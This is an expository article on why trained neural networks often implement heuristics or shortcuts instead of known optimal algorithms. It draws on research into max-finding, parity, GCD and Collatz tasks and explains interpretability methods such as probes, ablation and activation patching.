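# When learned networks implement heuristics instead of the known optimal algorithm

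## Algorithms, heuristics and how researchers look inside a network

A known optimal algorithm is a procedure that people can state and that gives the correct answer or the best move on every valid input. Euclid's algorithm, for example, finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. It divides the larger by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. In Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from heaps, a short calculation on the binary digits of the heap sizes (the exclusive-or, or XOR) finds a winning move whenever one exists.

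A neural network learns its procedure from examples. A training program adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the right answers. Nobody writes the steps, and training doesn't require them to be Euclid's steps or the XOR rule. A network can score very well on such a task while computing something else, and what it computes determines where it will fail.

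### A network that reports the largest number

Suppose someone trains a network to output the largest number in a list of four different whole numbers between 0 and 63. The known optimal algorithm is to go through the list and keep the largest number so far. But in 99% of the training lists the numbers are in ascending order, and in the other 1% they are in random order. The rule "report the last item" never compares two numbers, yet it is right on all the ascending lists and a quarter of the others, which gives it a training accuracy of 99.25%. Its accuracy would be 25% on lists in random order and zero on descending lists.

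"Report the last item" is a heuristic, a rule that is right on many inputs but not all. It is also a shortcut, a heuristic that works because of a regularity in the training data or a fixed input size, and fails when that changes. Many heuristics are not shortcuts. Counting the pieces to judge who is ahead in chess works in most positions, wherever they come from, whereas these lists are in ascending order only because someone happened to put them together that way.

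A network that memorizes instead stores training examples with their answers. There are 635,376 ascending lists of this kind, so a large enough network could in principle store a good part of them as a table. Testing on new lists from the same source would quickly expose the table, which has no entries for them, but would not expose the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by which tests they pass. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on new data of the same sort, while a shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars had always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, and the network relied on location. When the shapes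 moved, its accuracy fell to chance. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all have sorted the original pictures correctly, so no amount of testing on such pictures could have distinguished the three rules.

A network's training distribution is the set of inputs it was trained on, together with their frequencies, and any other input is out of distribution. In this example, a list of five numbers would be out of distribution even if it were ascending. Length generalization is the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any in training, and a network can lack it even if it handles every four-number list correctly.

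A bag of heuristics is a collection of many simple rules whose contributions add up to an answer. For the lists, one rule might raise the scores of all answers from 51 to 63 whenever some item exceeds 50, and another might favour the last item whenever it is larger than the first. There might be hundreds of such rules, and the network would give the answer with the highest total score. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the mechanism it found in language models doing arithmetic, which it distinguishes from both a general algorithm and memorization. One of the rules it found favours answers between 150 and 180 on subtractions whose result lies in that range. A rule like this can't single out the answer by itself, but enough overlapping rules can.

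People who study such networks ask at least three easily confused questions: whether the outputs are right, whether the internal procedure is the expected one, and on which inputs that procedure is valid. A test score measures only whether the outputs are right on the inputs tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two networks with identical input-output behaviour may run radically different computations, one robust and one brittle. An unexpected procedure can still be correct. A network that sorted the whole list before reading off the top number would be roundabout but entirely correct, and a bag of rules could conceivably be right on all 15 million or so possible lists. Some networks have a real algorithm that covers only part of the task, or that habits picked up in training sometimes override. In these mixed cases, whether the network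 uses the algorithm depends on the inputs.

### Layers, neurons, attention and logits

A network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neurons' outputs are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's inputs.

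Most of the language models and some of the game-playing networks that researchers have examined are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate vector of activations for each position in its input, such as a word, a number or a square of a board. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it can read from and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. Layers of ordinary neurons then transform each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so researchers can study what each one contributed. Finally, the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the answer 50 has a logit of 12 and the answer 31 has a logit of 9, then 50 is about twenty times as probable.

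In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the largest-number task without the lopsided lists. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to report the largest of four numbers drawn at random between 0 and 63. Average accuracy over all possible lists was 99.92%. The head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies what it has weighted into the output. This is a soft way of finding a maximum, because smaller numbers also get some weight. On the list 39, 39, 39, 40, the largest number gets only about 53% of the weight. The copying is also dependable only for numbers above 6 or so. If all four numbers are smaller than that, as in roughly 0.01% of lists, the procedure is not guaranteed to work, and the accuracy figure does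 not show where this limit lies.

### What fits into one pass

The textbook procedure for the maximum is a loop, and a network with a fixed number of layers cannot loop. It gets one pass from input to output, and any step that needs the result of an earlier step has to sit in a later layer. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, treats networks as programs under this constraint and builds them by hand. The larger of two numbers takes a single neuron plus a connection that carries y forward:

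max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

With x = 50 and y = 31 this gives 19 + 31 = 50, and with the two swapped it gives 0 + 50 = 50. Finding the largest of 4,096 numbers by going through the list takes 4,095 such comparisons, one after another. A knockout tournament, which runs all the comparisons in a round at the same time, takes 12 rounds and so fits into about 12 layers. Huybrechs constructs a network that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly, following a sorting method that engineers designed for parallel hardware. It has 107 layers and 112 billion weights, of which all but 15.4 million are zero. These networks are constructed rather than trained, and whether training would find them is a separate question.

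Euclid's algorithm is harder to fit into a fixed number of layers, because the number of steps depends on the input. It needs three divisions for 48 and 18 but nine for 89 and 55, which are not much bigger. A network with room for five divisions could carry out the algorithm exactly and still be right on only some pairs. Theorists have proved general limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute. A language model that writes out intermediate steps makes a new pass through its layers for each piece of text it writes, which partly restores the ability to loop.

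So which procedure is optimal depends on how much computation is available. The best procedure given unlimited steps may be impossible for a twelve-layer network to run, and the most accurate rule the network can run may well be a heuristic. Chess is an extreme example. Searching every line to the end of the game would give perfect play, and that procedure is easy to write down, but no computer could finish it from the opening position.

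### Networks that play games

Programs for chess and Go in the style of AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, divide the work between learned networks and a search that people wrote. The policy network takes a position and assigns each legal move a probability, in effect a list of moves worth considering. The value network takes a position and estimates who is winning. (The two are often a single network with two outputs.)

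Tree search uses the policy and value networks to explore future moves explicitly. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that the policy network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position it has not examined. The value network scores that position, and the program uses the score to update the averages for the moves that led there. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, then typically plays the move it explored most. A program's strength is hard to interpret without knowing its visits, the number of positions it explores per move. Search can correct a bad suggestion from the policy network if it reaches the line that refutes it.

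Without tree search, the policy network can still play in a single pass, often well. It might only be recognizing patterns, or it might be looking ahead, which means representing future moves internally and using them to choose the present one. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computation to tell which. Scoring its moves is not enough, even against an oracle (a program or table that gives the provably correct move).

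### Tools for looking inside

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods for looking inside a network into those that observe it as it runs and those that change something in it and see what effect this has. Roughly, observation can establish that information is present in the activations, but showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity off a network's activations. They record the activations on many inputs, label each with the quantity of interest (the largest number in the list, say), fit the classifier, and test it on inputs they held back. They keep the classifier simple because a more complex probe, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes, may infer features that the network itself does not use. A successful probe shows that the information is present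 in an easily readable form, but not that any later part of the network uses it. In the last-item network, a probe for "the largest number" would succeed on at least 99% of training-style lists because the last item is almost always the largest. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, since it may be present in nonlinear form. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies these tools to a transformer for particle physics, therefore treats linear probes as giving a lower bound.

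Ablation means switching off part of a network and measuring what changes. Researchers may set the part's output to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. The average is often safer, because zero can push the network into a state that never occurs naturally. If performance drops, the network was using that part on those inputs. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the component of their small transformers that lets attention depend on a number's position in the list, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Accuracy would have dropped if the networks had been reporting the last item.

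Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input, to test whether that activation causes the output. The usual method has three runs. On a clean run, the network gets the list 12, 50, 31, 7 and answers 50, and the researchers save its activations. On a corrupted run, it gets 12, 20, 31, 7 and answers 31. The researchers then run the corrupted list again with one activation copied from the clean run. If the answer changes to 50, that activation carries what the network uses to pick the answer. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one instead tests whether the network can do without the original value. The method requires two lists that the network answers differently. The last-item network would answer 7 to both lists here, so there would be no difference for patching to restore.

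The logit lens shows what a network would answer if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Researchers take the activations there, skip the remaining layers and apply the final step that produces logits. On the list 12, 50, 31, 7, a deeper network might show 7 in its early layers and 50 only near the end, which would suggest, but not prove, that later computation overrides an early guess. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one. Like the probe, it can show that an answer is present at a layer, but as Barez and colleagues stress, the network may not use that answer in what it does next.

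Faithfulness is a score for an explanation. After patching and ablation, researchers usually propose a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that they claim carries out the task. To check it they ablate everything else and see how much of the full network's performance the circuit reproduces on its own. Nikankin and colleagues measure performance by the logit of the correct answer, as a fraction of the highest logit, and compute

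faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full network − everything ablated)

If the full network scores 1.0, the fully ablated one 0.2 and the circuit 0.9, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. Their arithmetic circuit reached 0.96 on average. A high value means that the circuit is nearly enough to produce the behaviour on the test inputs, but it doesn't show whether the circuit implements an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. The choice of inputs also matters as much as it does for accuracy. Suppose a network ordinarily uses the last-item rule but switches to a proper comparison routine when a list is out of order. A circuit containing only the last-item rule would score close to 1 on the training distribution, yet it would leave out the only part of the network that can find the maximum of an unordered list.

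## Why training can settle on a heuristic

Training reduces a network's loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are, averaged over the training examples. Two procedures that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if they work very differently.

### What a rare mistake costs

If a class of inputs makes up a fraction p of the training examples, it contributes p times its own average loss to the total:

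training loss = p × (loss on the class) + (1 − p) × (loss on everything else)

The first term is also the most that training can gain by getting the class right. If p = 0.001, a rule that fails on every input in the class and succeeds everywhere else has an error rate of 0.1%. Networks usually train on small batches of examples and adjust their weights after each batch. With 128 examples per batch, about 88% of batches contain nothing from the class and so do nothing directly to correct the rule.

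That makes correction slow but not impossible. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, and it has no upper limit. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 1% on the rare class, the loss there is 4.6, and the class contributes 0.0046 to the total. That is about 8% of the total while the loss on everything else averages 0.05, but 82% once the rest has fallen to 0.001. At that point, the rare class is most of what remains to learn. So the argument is strongest when training stops early, or when p is so small that the class hardly ever appears. Game programs that learn from their own games can easily end up in the second situation (as with large cyclic groups of stones in Go, discussed later). If p is zero, nothing the network does on those inputs changes the total loss.

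### What a shallow network can compute

The known algorithm may also be a loop, which a network with few layers cannot run step by step. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a shallow transformer can do instead. They studied semiautomata, machines with a fixed, finite set of states that read a sequence one symbol at a time. Each new state depends only on the current state and the next symbol. Computing parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, takes just two states. Each 1 flips the state and each 0 leaves it alone.

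A network simulates a semiautomaton at length T if it gives the correct state after every symbol, for every sequence of that length. The direct method takes T steps. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T, so their shortcuts are exact at length T, not heuristics. They proved that transformers of modest width can simulate every semiautomaton with a number of layers proportional to log T. For "solvable" semiautomata, which are roughly those that break down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that a symbol can overwrite, the number of layers need not grow with T. Non-solvable ones contain something as complex as the group of all reorderings of five objects. For them, no fixed number of layers is enough at large T, given width polynomial in T and numerical precision of order log T, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which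 theorists generally don't expect.

The logarithm comes from the same idea as the knockout tournament for the maximum. Going through 16 bits one by one takes 16 updates to find the parity, but a network can instead take the XOR of neighbouring pairs and then pair up the results:

- Input: 1011001011100100
- Level 1: 10010110
- Level 2: 1111
- Level 3: 00
- Level 4: 0, so the number of 1s is even

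Computing the parity of 16 bits by combining them in pairs takes 15 XORs in 4 levels, and 1,024 bits would take only 10 levels. An even shallower method also works. One attention head weights every position equally, which yields the proportion of 1s, and the neurons after it turn the corresponding count into "even" or "odd". For 16 bits there are 17 possible counts. Ordinary neurons have no built-in operation for telling odd from even, so they must learn the answer for each count separately.

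This last detail seems to turn an exact solution into a heuristic. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For each semiautomaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of new sequences of the same kind right, though individual runs were erratic and some lost accuracy as training went on. But on parity, accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from the one half used in training, and the errors occurred on sequences with unusual numbers of 1s. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a state, stayed perfect on both tests.

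The loss accounting fits these failures well. Only about one in 1.8 billion random 100-bit strings has 80 or more 1s, and training used at most a million strings, so a network that counts would have had almost no chance to learn what to do with a count of 80. Still, the researchers inferred the counting from the pattern of errors and did not examine the parity networks' internals. They also found that when the transformer wrote down each state before computing the next, with its attention biased towards recent positions, it learned the step-by-step procedure and stayed correct on longer strings.

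### Why parity is hard to learn from examples

A network that can represent parity won't necessarily learn it through training. If you know 15 of 16 random bits, the last bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its value decides the parity. A network that uses 15 of the bits correctly therefore does no better than one that ignores them all. In the largest-number task, by contrast, using one item already helps and using two helps more, so training can improve the network a little at a time.

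Theorists make this precise with the statistical query model, in which a learner sees only slightly noisy averages over many examples. Gradient training behaves much like such a learner when its gradient estimates are imprecise. Suppose the answer is the parity of 10 bits out of 100, and the learner isn't told which 10. There are about 17 trillion possible sets, and according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), a statistical query learner can do little better than try them all. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) gives the rates for n bits: the number of queries grows exponentially with n if any subset may matter, and like n to a power proportional to k if exactly k bits matter. The examples do contain enough information to identify the 10 bits. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving systems of linear equations, would find them from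 little more than 100 noise-free examples.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out a gap in these theorems. They show that every such learner fails on some parity, but a particular parity, such as that of all the bits, could still be easy to learn. In practice, standard training fails on the parity of all the bits at moderate lengths. The paper also notes that gradient descent can learn any parity if the network and its starting weights are designed so that training in effect carries out Gaussian elimination. The obstacle therefore lies in ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights. It also matters for games, because the XOR rule for Nim takes the parity of each binary digit across the heap sizes.

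The transformers of Liu and colleagues probably learned parity on 100 bits because their training data gave the correct state after every symbol. The first state depends on one bit, the second on two, and so on, which restores the partial credit. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the intermediate states, in a harder task than parity, transformers could fail to find a good solution while a recurrent network still did. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that parity is hard to learn from final answers alone and that transformers can learn it efficiently with intermediate steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a parity task on which supervised training followed by standard reinforcement learning failed, while a method that gradually revealed worked solutions succeeded.

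### What the training examples include

Easy examples can serve the same purpose as intermediate answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the model writes out steps but earns a reward only for a correct final answer. In the paper's puzzle, the model sees a starting point and the jumbled links of two separate chains, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Following the links one by one solves the puzzle. An inefficient procedure that mostly moves backwards also reaches the right end eventually, and it earns the same reward.

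A one-layer transformer with a slight initial preference for stepping forward provably learns to follow the links, provided that a fixed share of the training puzzles start near the end of a chain. The training time grows with the square of the chain length, and the learned procedure works from any starting point. If every puzzle starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after training for a time exponential in the chain length. The reason is similar to the one for parity. An untrained model that starts far from the end will almost certainly jump between chains on the way, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good.

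Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of equations graded by how much reasoning they require. On test problems of difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy after training only on that difficulty and 96.2% after training on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15. A mixture of 1 to 10, with no example as hard as the test, still gave 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems did not work either. On a version with a single chain of dependencies, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then computed forward along it. This result describes only the steps the model wrote, and the computation behind each step could still be a bag of heuristics. The impossibility proof is also limited, because it covers only the simplified transformer and puzzle.

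Sometimes training recovers a rule even though part of it is missing from the examples. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers on rows of bits in which each new bit is the XOR of the old one and its two neighbours. Three bits have eight possible patterns, and Gray excluded one of them from the loss wherever it occurred. Guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong answer, since changing any one bit flips the XOR. With long training, 47 of 60 runs still recovered the correct output for the hidden pattern, compared with 8 of 80 with short training. The networks predicted four time steps in a row, each from the one before, so training could correct a mistake on the hidden pattern through the errors it caused in later predictions that did count towards the loss. On a related rule with eight hidden patterns out of 32, all ten runs succeeded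 when the network predicted successive steps in this way, and none did when it predicted a single step.

Gray's second task left more room for a shortcut. The network had to infer from examples which two operations had been applied to whole numbers between 0 and 63, and then apply them to a new number. The seven possible operations, such as XOR, OR and shifting the binary digits one place to the right, gave 49 ordered pairs, and each run left one pair out of training. Accuracy on the pairs seen in training was 88–94% in every run, but accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 9.2% to 73.2% (for XOR followed by OR), with a mean of 41.8%. Right shift followed by XOR got 28.2%. Gray's explanation is that a right shift destroys information (50 and 51 both become 25), so a rough version of the operation can fit the visible examples without being right on the missing pair.

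This may be part of the explanation, but OR also loses information, and it belongs to the pair with the highest score. Gray found the lowest scores among pairs of closely related operations, such as OR with AND, which are easy to confuse. The examples also contained enough information to solve the task. A hand-written program that estimated a table for each operation from the training data, then tried all pairs, got 99.8% on right shift followed by XOR. But nothing in the loss pushed the network to learn the operations as separate, reusable parts.

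A shortcut that works on one task may also make it harder to learn others later. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compares two language-model designs on small logic puzzles. BERT has separate weights for each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, which makes it more like a loop. Each puzzle is a jumbled chain of clauses in which every variable either copies or flips the one before. After training on chains of four, both models got the fourth variable right 100% of the time. On the fifth and sixth, BERT was at chance (50%), whereas ALBERT could still work them out.

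The researchers then trained both models on two more versions of the puzzle, identical in structure but with a different symbol for the flip. ALBERT learned each new version faster. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs never learned the later versions. Both models forgot the old versions almost completely unless the researchers mixed in about 1% of the old examples, so forgetting was not specific to the shortcut. When puzzles combined flips from different versions, a small ALBERT scored about 35% on the fifth variable, or nearly 60% with old examples mixed into its training. It scored 85% when trained on combined puzzles from the start. When the researchers introduced the combinations gradually, ALBERT came close to that level, but BERT did not.

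Redman and colleagues inferred the difference from attention patterns, without intervening on them. In ALBERT, each clause attended mainly to the clause before it, as a loop would require, while in BERT's later layers attention concentrated on a single item in the first clause. Since only BERT had the shortcut, the comparison can't separate the effect of the shortcut from that of the architecture.

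### Does training prefer simple rules?

According to a well-known argument, training should find the optimal algorithm. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, trace this argument to a puzzle from 2017. Large image networks can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, so they are flexible enough to memorize, yet they do well on new images when trained on real labels. Among the many functions that fit the training data, training must somehow favour functions that also work on new images. Belkin, Wilson, Mingard and others have proposed that it favours simple ones. Euclid's algorithm is much shorter to state than a thousand special cases, so a preference for simplicity ought to lead training to the algorithm.

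Some evidence supports a bias towards simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites work showing that networks have this bias even before training, and that strengthening it improves results on images. Gray's recovered XOR entry is also consistent with the bias, since the complete rule is simpler than the rule with one exception.

The weak point of this explanation is the meaning of "simple". Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that classical learning theory proves a link between simplicity and success on new data, but the simplicity in question is that of the whole set of functions a learner can choose from. They know of no such theorem for an individual function, whose simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Parity, for example, takes one line of code but is among the hardest functions for an ordinary network to learn from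 examples. A sorting experiment discussed in a later section also counts against the general claim. Teney and colleagues, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, argue that the tendency toward simple functions suits images but not, for instance, data in tables.

Even a proof would cover only new examples from the same source as the training data, which is what "new data" means in this theory. The rule "report the last item" generalizes very well by that standard.

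The simple rule may also be the shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. With N examples, the cost of a rule in bits is

total cost = length of the rule + N × (average excess loss per example)

Description length adds the bits needed to state a rule to the bits of loss on the data. Suppose that handling the rare class from before (p = 0.001) adds 1,000 bits to the rule and saves 5 bits on each rare example. The average saving is 0.005 bits per example, so the longer rule gives a shorter total only beyond 200,000 examples. With fewer examples, a preference for short descriptions favours the heuristic.

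To test the formula, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In a second set-up the images also carried small watermarks, which predicted the answer better than shape did but took a lot of memorizing. There the networks used shape at intermediate amounts of data and watermarks when they had more, so extra data made them less reliable on images without watermarks. Across all variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The real networks changed over gradually, though, and the clues were designed to be separable, unlike the features of a chess position. How far the formula applies to such tasks is unknown. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon,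 Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the field but concede that it still has no unified account of why networks learn what they do.

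## Arithmetic models characterized from their answers alone

Researchers can find out what a particular network has learned even without a theory that predicts what training will produce, and for some tasks they don't need to look inside the network. Arithmetic suits this approach because a short program can compute the right answer to any question and the experimenter can choose the questions. Researchers give a trained network selected numbers, sort its answers by some mathematical property of the input, and look for a rule that predicts them. The wrong answers are the most useful because faulty procedures fail in different ways, while all correct procedures give the same answers.

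### Greatest common divisors

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers, most with four layers, to find the greatest common divisor of two random whole numbers between 1 and a million. Each network took the numbers as digits in a fixed base and output its answer in the same base. There are a trillion possible pairs and training always used fresh ones, so memorizing them would not have helped. Charton measured each network's accuracy on random pairs, and also counted how many of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100 it got right, using about 1,000 test pairs for each divisor.

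In base 10, the best network reached 84.7% accuracy but got only 13 of the 100 divisors right. Three rules describe its answers:

- It gives the same answer to practically all pairs that have the same greatest common divisor.
- The answer is correct if that divisor is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 or 100.
- Otherwise, the answer is the largest number on this list that divides the true one.

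The greatest common divisor of 345,015 and 720,030 is 15, which Euclid's algorithm finds in six divisions. The network's rule gives 5 for this pair, as it does for every pair whose greatest common divisor is 15.

All the numbers on the list are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10, so the last few digits of a number show whether it is divisible by them. A multiple of 5 ends in 0 or 5, for instance, whereas testing for a multiple of 3 requires all the digits. In base 2, the rule amounts to counting the zeros at the end of each number and raising 2 to the smaller count. For 8 and 12 (1000 and 1100), the smaller count is two, which gives the correct answer, 2² = 4. For 7 and 14 (111 and 1110), the smaller count is zero, which gives 1 instead of 7.

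A network can score 84.7% with such a short list because small divisors are very common:

share of random pairs with greatest common divisor k ≈ 6 / (π²k²)

| True divisor | Share of random pairs | Answer in base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.79% | 1 |
| 2 | 15.20% | 2 |
| 3 | 6.75% | 1 (wrong) |
| 4 | 3.80% | 4 |
| 5 | 2.43% | 5 |
| 6 | 1.69% | 2 (wrong) |
| 7 | 1.24% | 1 (wrong) |
| 15 | 0.27% | 5 (wrong) |

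Summing the formula over the 13 correct divisors gives 84.3%, close to the measured accuracy. The divisors 1, 2, 4 and 5 contribute 82.2 percentage points of this, and the other nine add about two.

The errors also depend on the base, which they would not if the network were running Euclid's algorithm. In base 11, accuracy was 61.8%, barely better than always answering 1. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, it was 96.8%, though the network still got 62 of the first 100 divisors wrong. Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 weights scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

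### How the list grows

Networks learn new divisors several at a time. In base 30, one network predicted 17 divisors correctly early in training. It then learned 25, 50, 75 and 100 together, later 8, 24, 40 and 72, and finally 27 and 54. The three rules held throughout training.

In large bases, networks sometimes learn small primes that do not divide the base, but much later. One network in base 1000 had learned the same 13 divisors as the base-10 network after about 25 million examples. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time. After about 56 million examples it still got almost no pairs with divisor 3 right, but 1.5 million examples later it got 93% right. It then learned multiples of 3, for a total of 22 correct divisors. Charton relates this to grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training set, although here there was no fixed training set.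 Rarity can't be the whole reason for the delay, because pairs with divisor 3 are about 70 times as common as pairs with divisor 25, which the network had learned long before. Divisibility by 25 can be read from the last digit in base 1000, unlike divisibility by 3.

The choice of training examples made a large difference. With uniform sampling, 90% of the numbers are above 100,000, so the training data almost never includes an easy case like 6 and 9. Charton instead sampled on a logarithmic scale, so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones. This raised the base-10 network from 13 correct divisors to 48. Also making large divisors more common, with each divisor k appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/k, raised several large-base networks to 91, which is every divisor up to 100 except the nine primes above 53.

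Accuracy on random pairs poorly reflected this progress. In base 1000, making large divisors more common raised the number of correct divisors from 71 to 91, while accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.9%. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) therefore counted correct divisors rather than accuracy, which they called overly optimistic for this task. They also found that networks learn more divisors when they see repeated examples. After about a billion training examples, networks that cycled through 25 million different pairs got 62 divisors right on average, compared with 27 for networks that always saw new pairs.

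The simple description no longer holds when all divisors from 1 to 100 are equally common in training. The base-10 network still sorted pairs into the same classes, but its answer for each class kept changing. Pairs whose divisor has no factor of 2 or 5 all got the answer 1 at one test, mostly 19 or 11 at the next, and 73 at the one after. Accuracy on random pairs went from 81% to 6% to 4%, while the number of correct divisors stayed at about 14. The network apparently can't distinguish between divisors in the same class. The smallest is normally the most common and so the best guess, but when all are equally common, no guess is better than another.

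In base 1000, even this looser description eventually failed. At one point the network gave 18 different answers for a single class, none of them more than 13% of the time. It later got 95 of the 100 divisors right, but was right on only 43% of pairs with divisor 1. Because 61% of random pairs have divisor 1, its accuracy on random pairs can't have been much above 60%.

Charton calls the learned procedure a sieve, because each new prime splits the existing classes into multiples and non-multiples, and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. It would be another correct algorithm if the list of primes and their powers were complete, but the networks learned only partial lists, so it is a heuristic that is exact when the true divisor is on the list and wrong otherwise.

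### Long Collatz steps

The second task has a more complicated known algorithm. A Collatz sequence halves a number if it is even and replaces n by (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained networks to jump several steps ahead. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number and runs two loops:

1. While the number is odd, replace n by (3n + 1)/2. Call the number of repetitions k.
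2. While the number is even, halve it. Call the number of repetitions k′.

Starting from 19, the first loop gives 29 and 44, and the second gives 22 and 11. So k = 2, k′ = 2 and the answer is 11. If the loop lengths are known, a formula gives the result directly:

result = ((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

Fifty-six transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, were trained on about 300 million odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. It rose in jumps during training, and the levels between jumps were the same across bases. The networks also succeeded on the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 networks, both about 81% accurate, were right or wrong together on 98% of test numbers.

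Sorting the test numbers by their last binary digits explained the levels. For endings of sufficient length, each network got either over 95% of the numbers with a given ending right or less than 1%. The endings come in a fixed order:

| Binary endings added | Loop lengths (k, k′) | Predicted accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | (1, 1) | 25% | Base 3: 24.8% |
| 1011 | (2, 1) | 37.5% | Base 11: 37.3% |
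| 1101 and 00111 | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.25% | Base 5: 55.4% |
| 00101, 10011 and 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% | Base 27: 71.4% |

The base-11 network, for example, had learned the endings 001 and 1011. One whole number in eight ends in 001 and one in sixteen ends in 1011. The test used only odd numbers, which doubles both shares, so the expected accuracy is 2(1/8 + 1/16) = 37.5%.

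The endings matter because they determine the loop lengths. It is easy to show that the first loop runs once for each 1 at the end of the binary number. It is less obvious that the ending also determines the length of the second loop. Charton and Narayanan proved this after seeing the networks' results: the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both lengths. Each class of endings therefore corresponds to one pair of loop lengths, and the networks learn the pairs roughly from the shortest loops to the longest.

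### Right arithmetic, wrong loop length

The correct answer is always odd, but over a third of the base-11 network's answers were too large by a factor of exactly 2, 4 or a higher power of two. The network had learned first loops of length 1 and 2 but second loops only of length 1, so it stopped halving too early when the second loop was longer. Three quarters of odd numbers have a first loop of length 1 or 2, and half of those need more than one halving, so 37.5% of all answers should be too large in this way. The measured share was 37.2%.

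If the first loop is longer than any the network has learned, the network usually answers as if the loop had the longest learned length and were followed by a single halving. Charton and Narayanan find that in more than 90% of failures, the network does the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths.

Many of these answers are only approximately what the formula gives, so they are not strictly right. In base 26, most of the answers that are too large miss the exact multiple by a small odd amount, often 1, 13 or 169. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which every correct answer was odd. In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, so they think the network learned to end its answers with an odd digit, even when its own calculation gives an even number.

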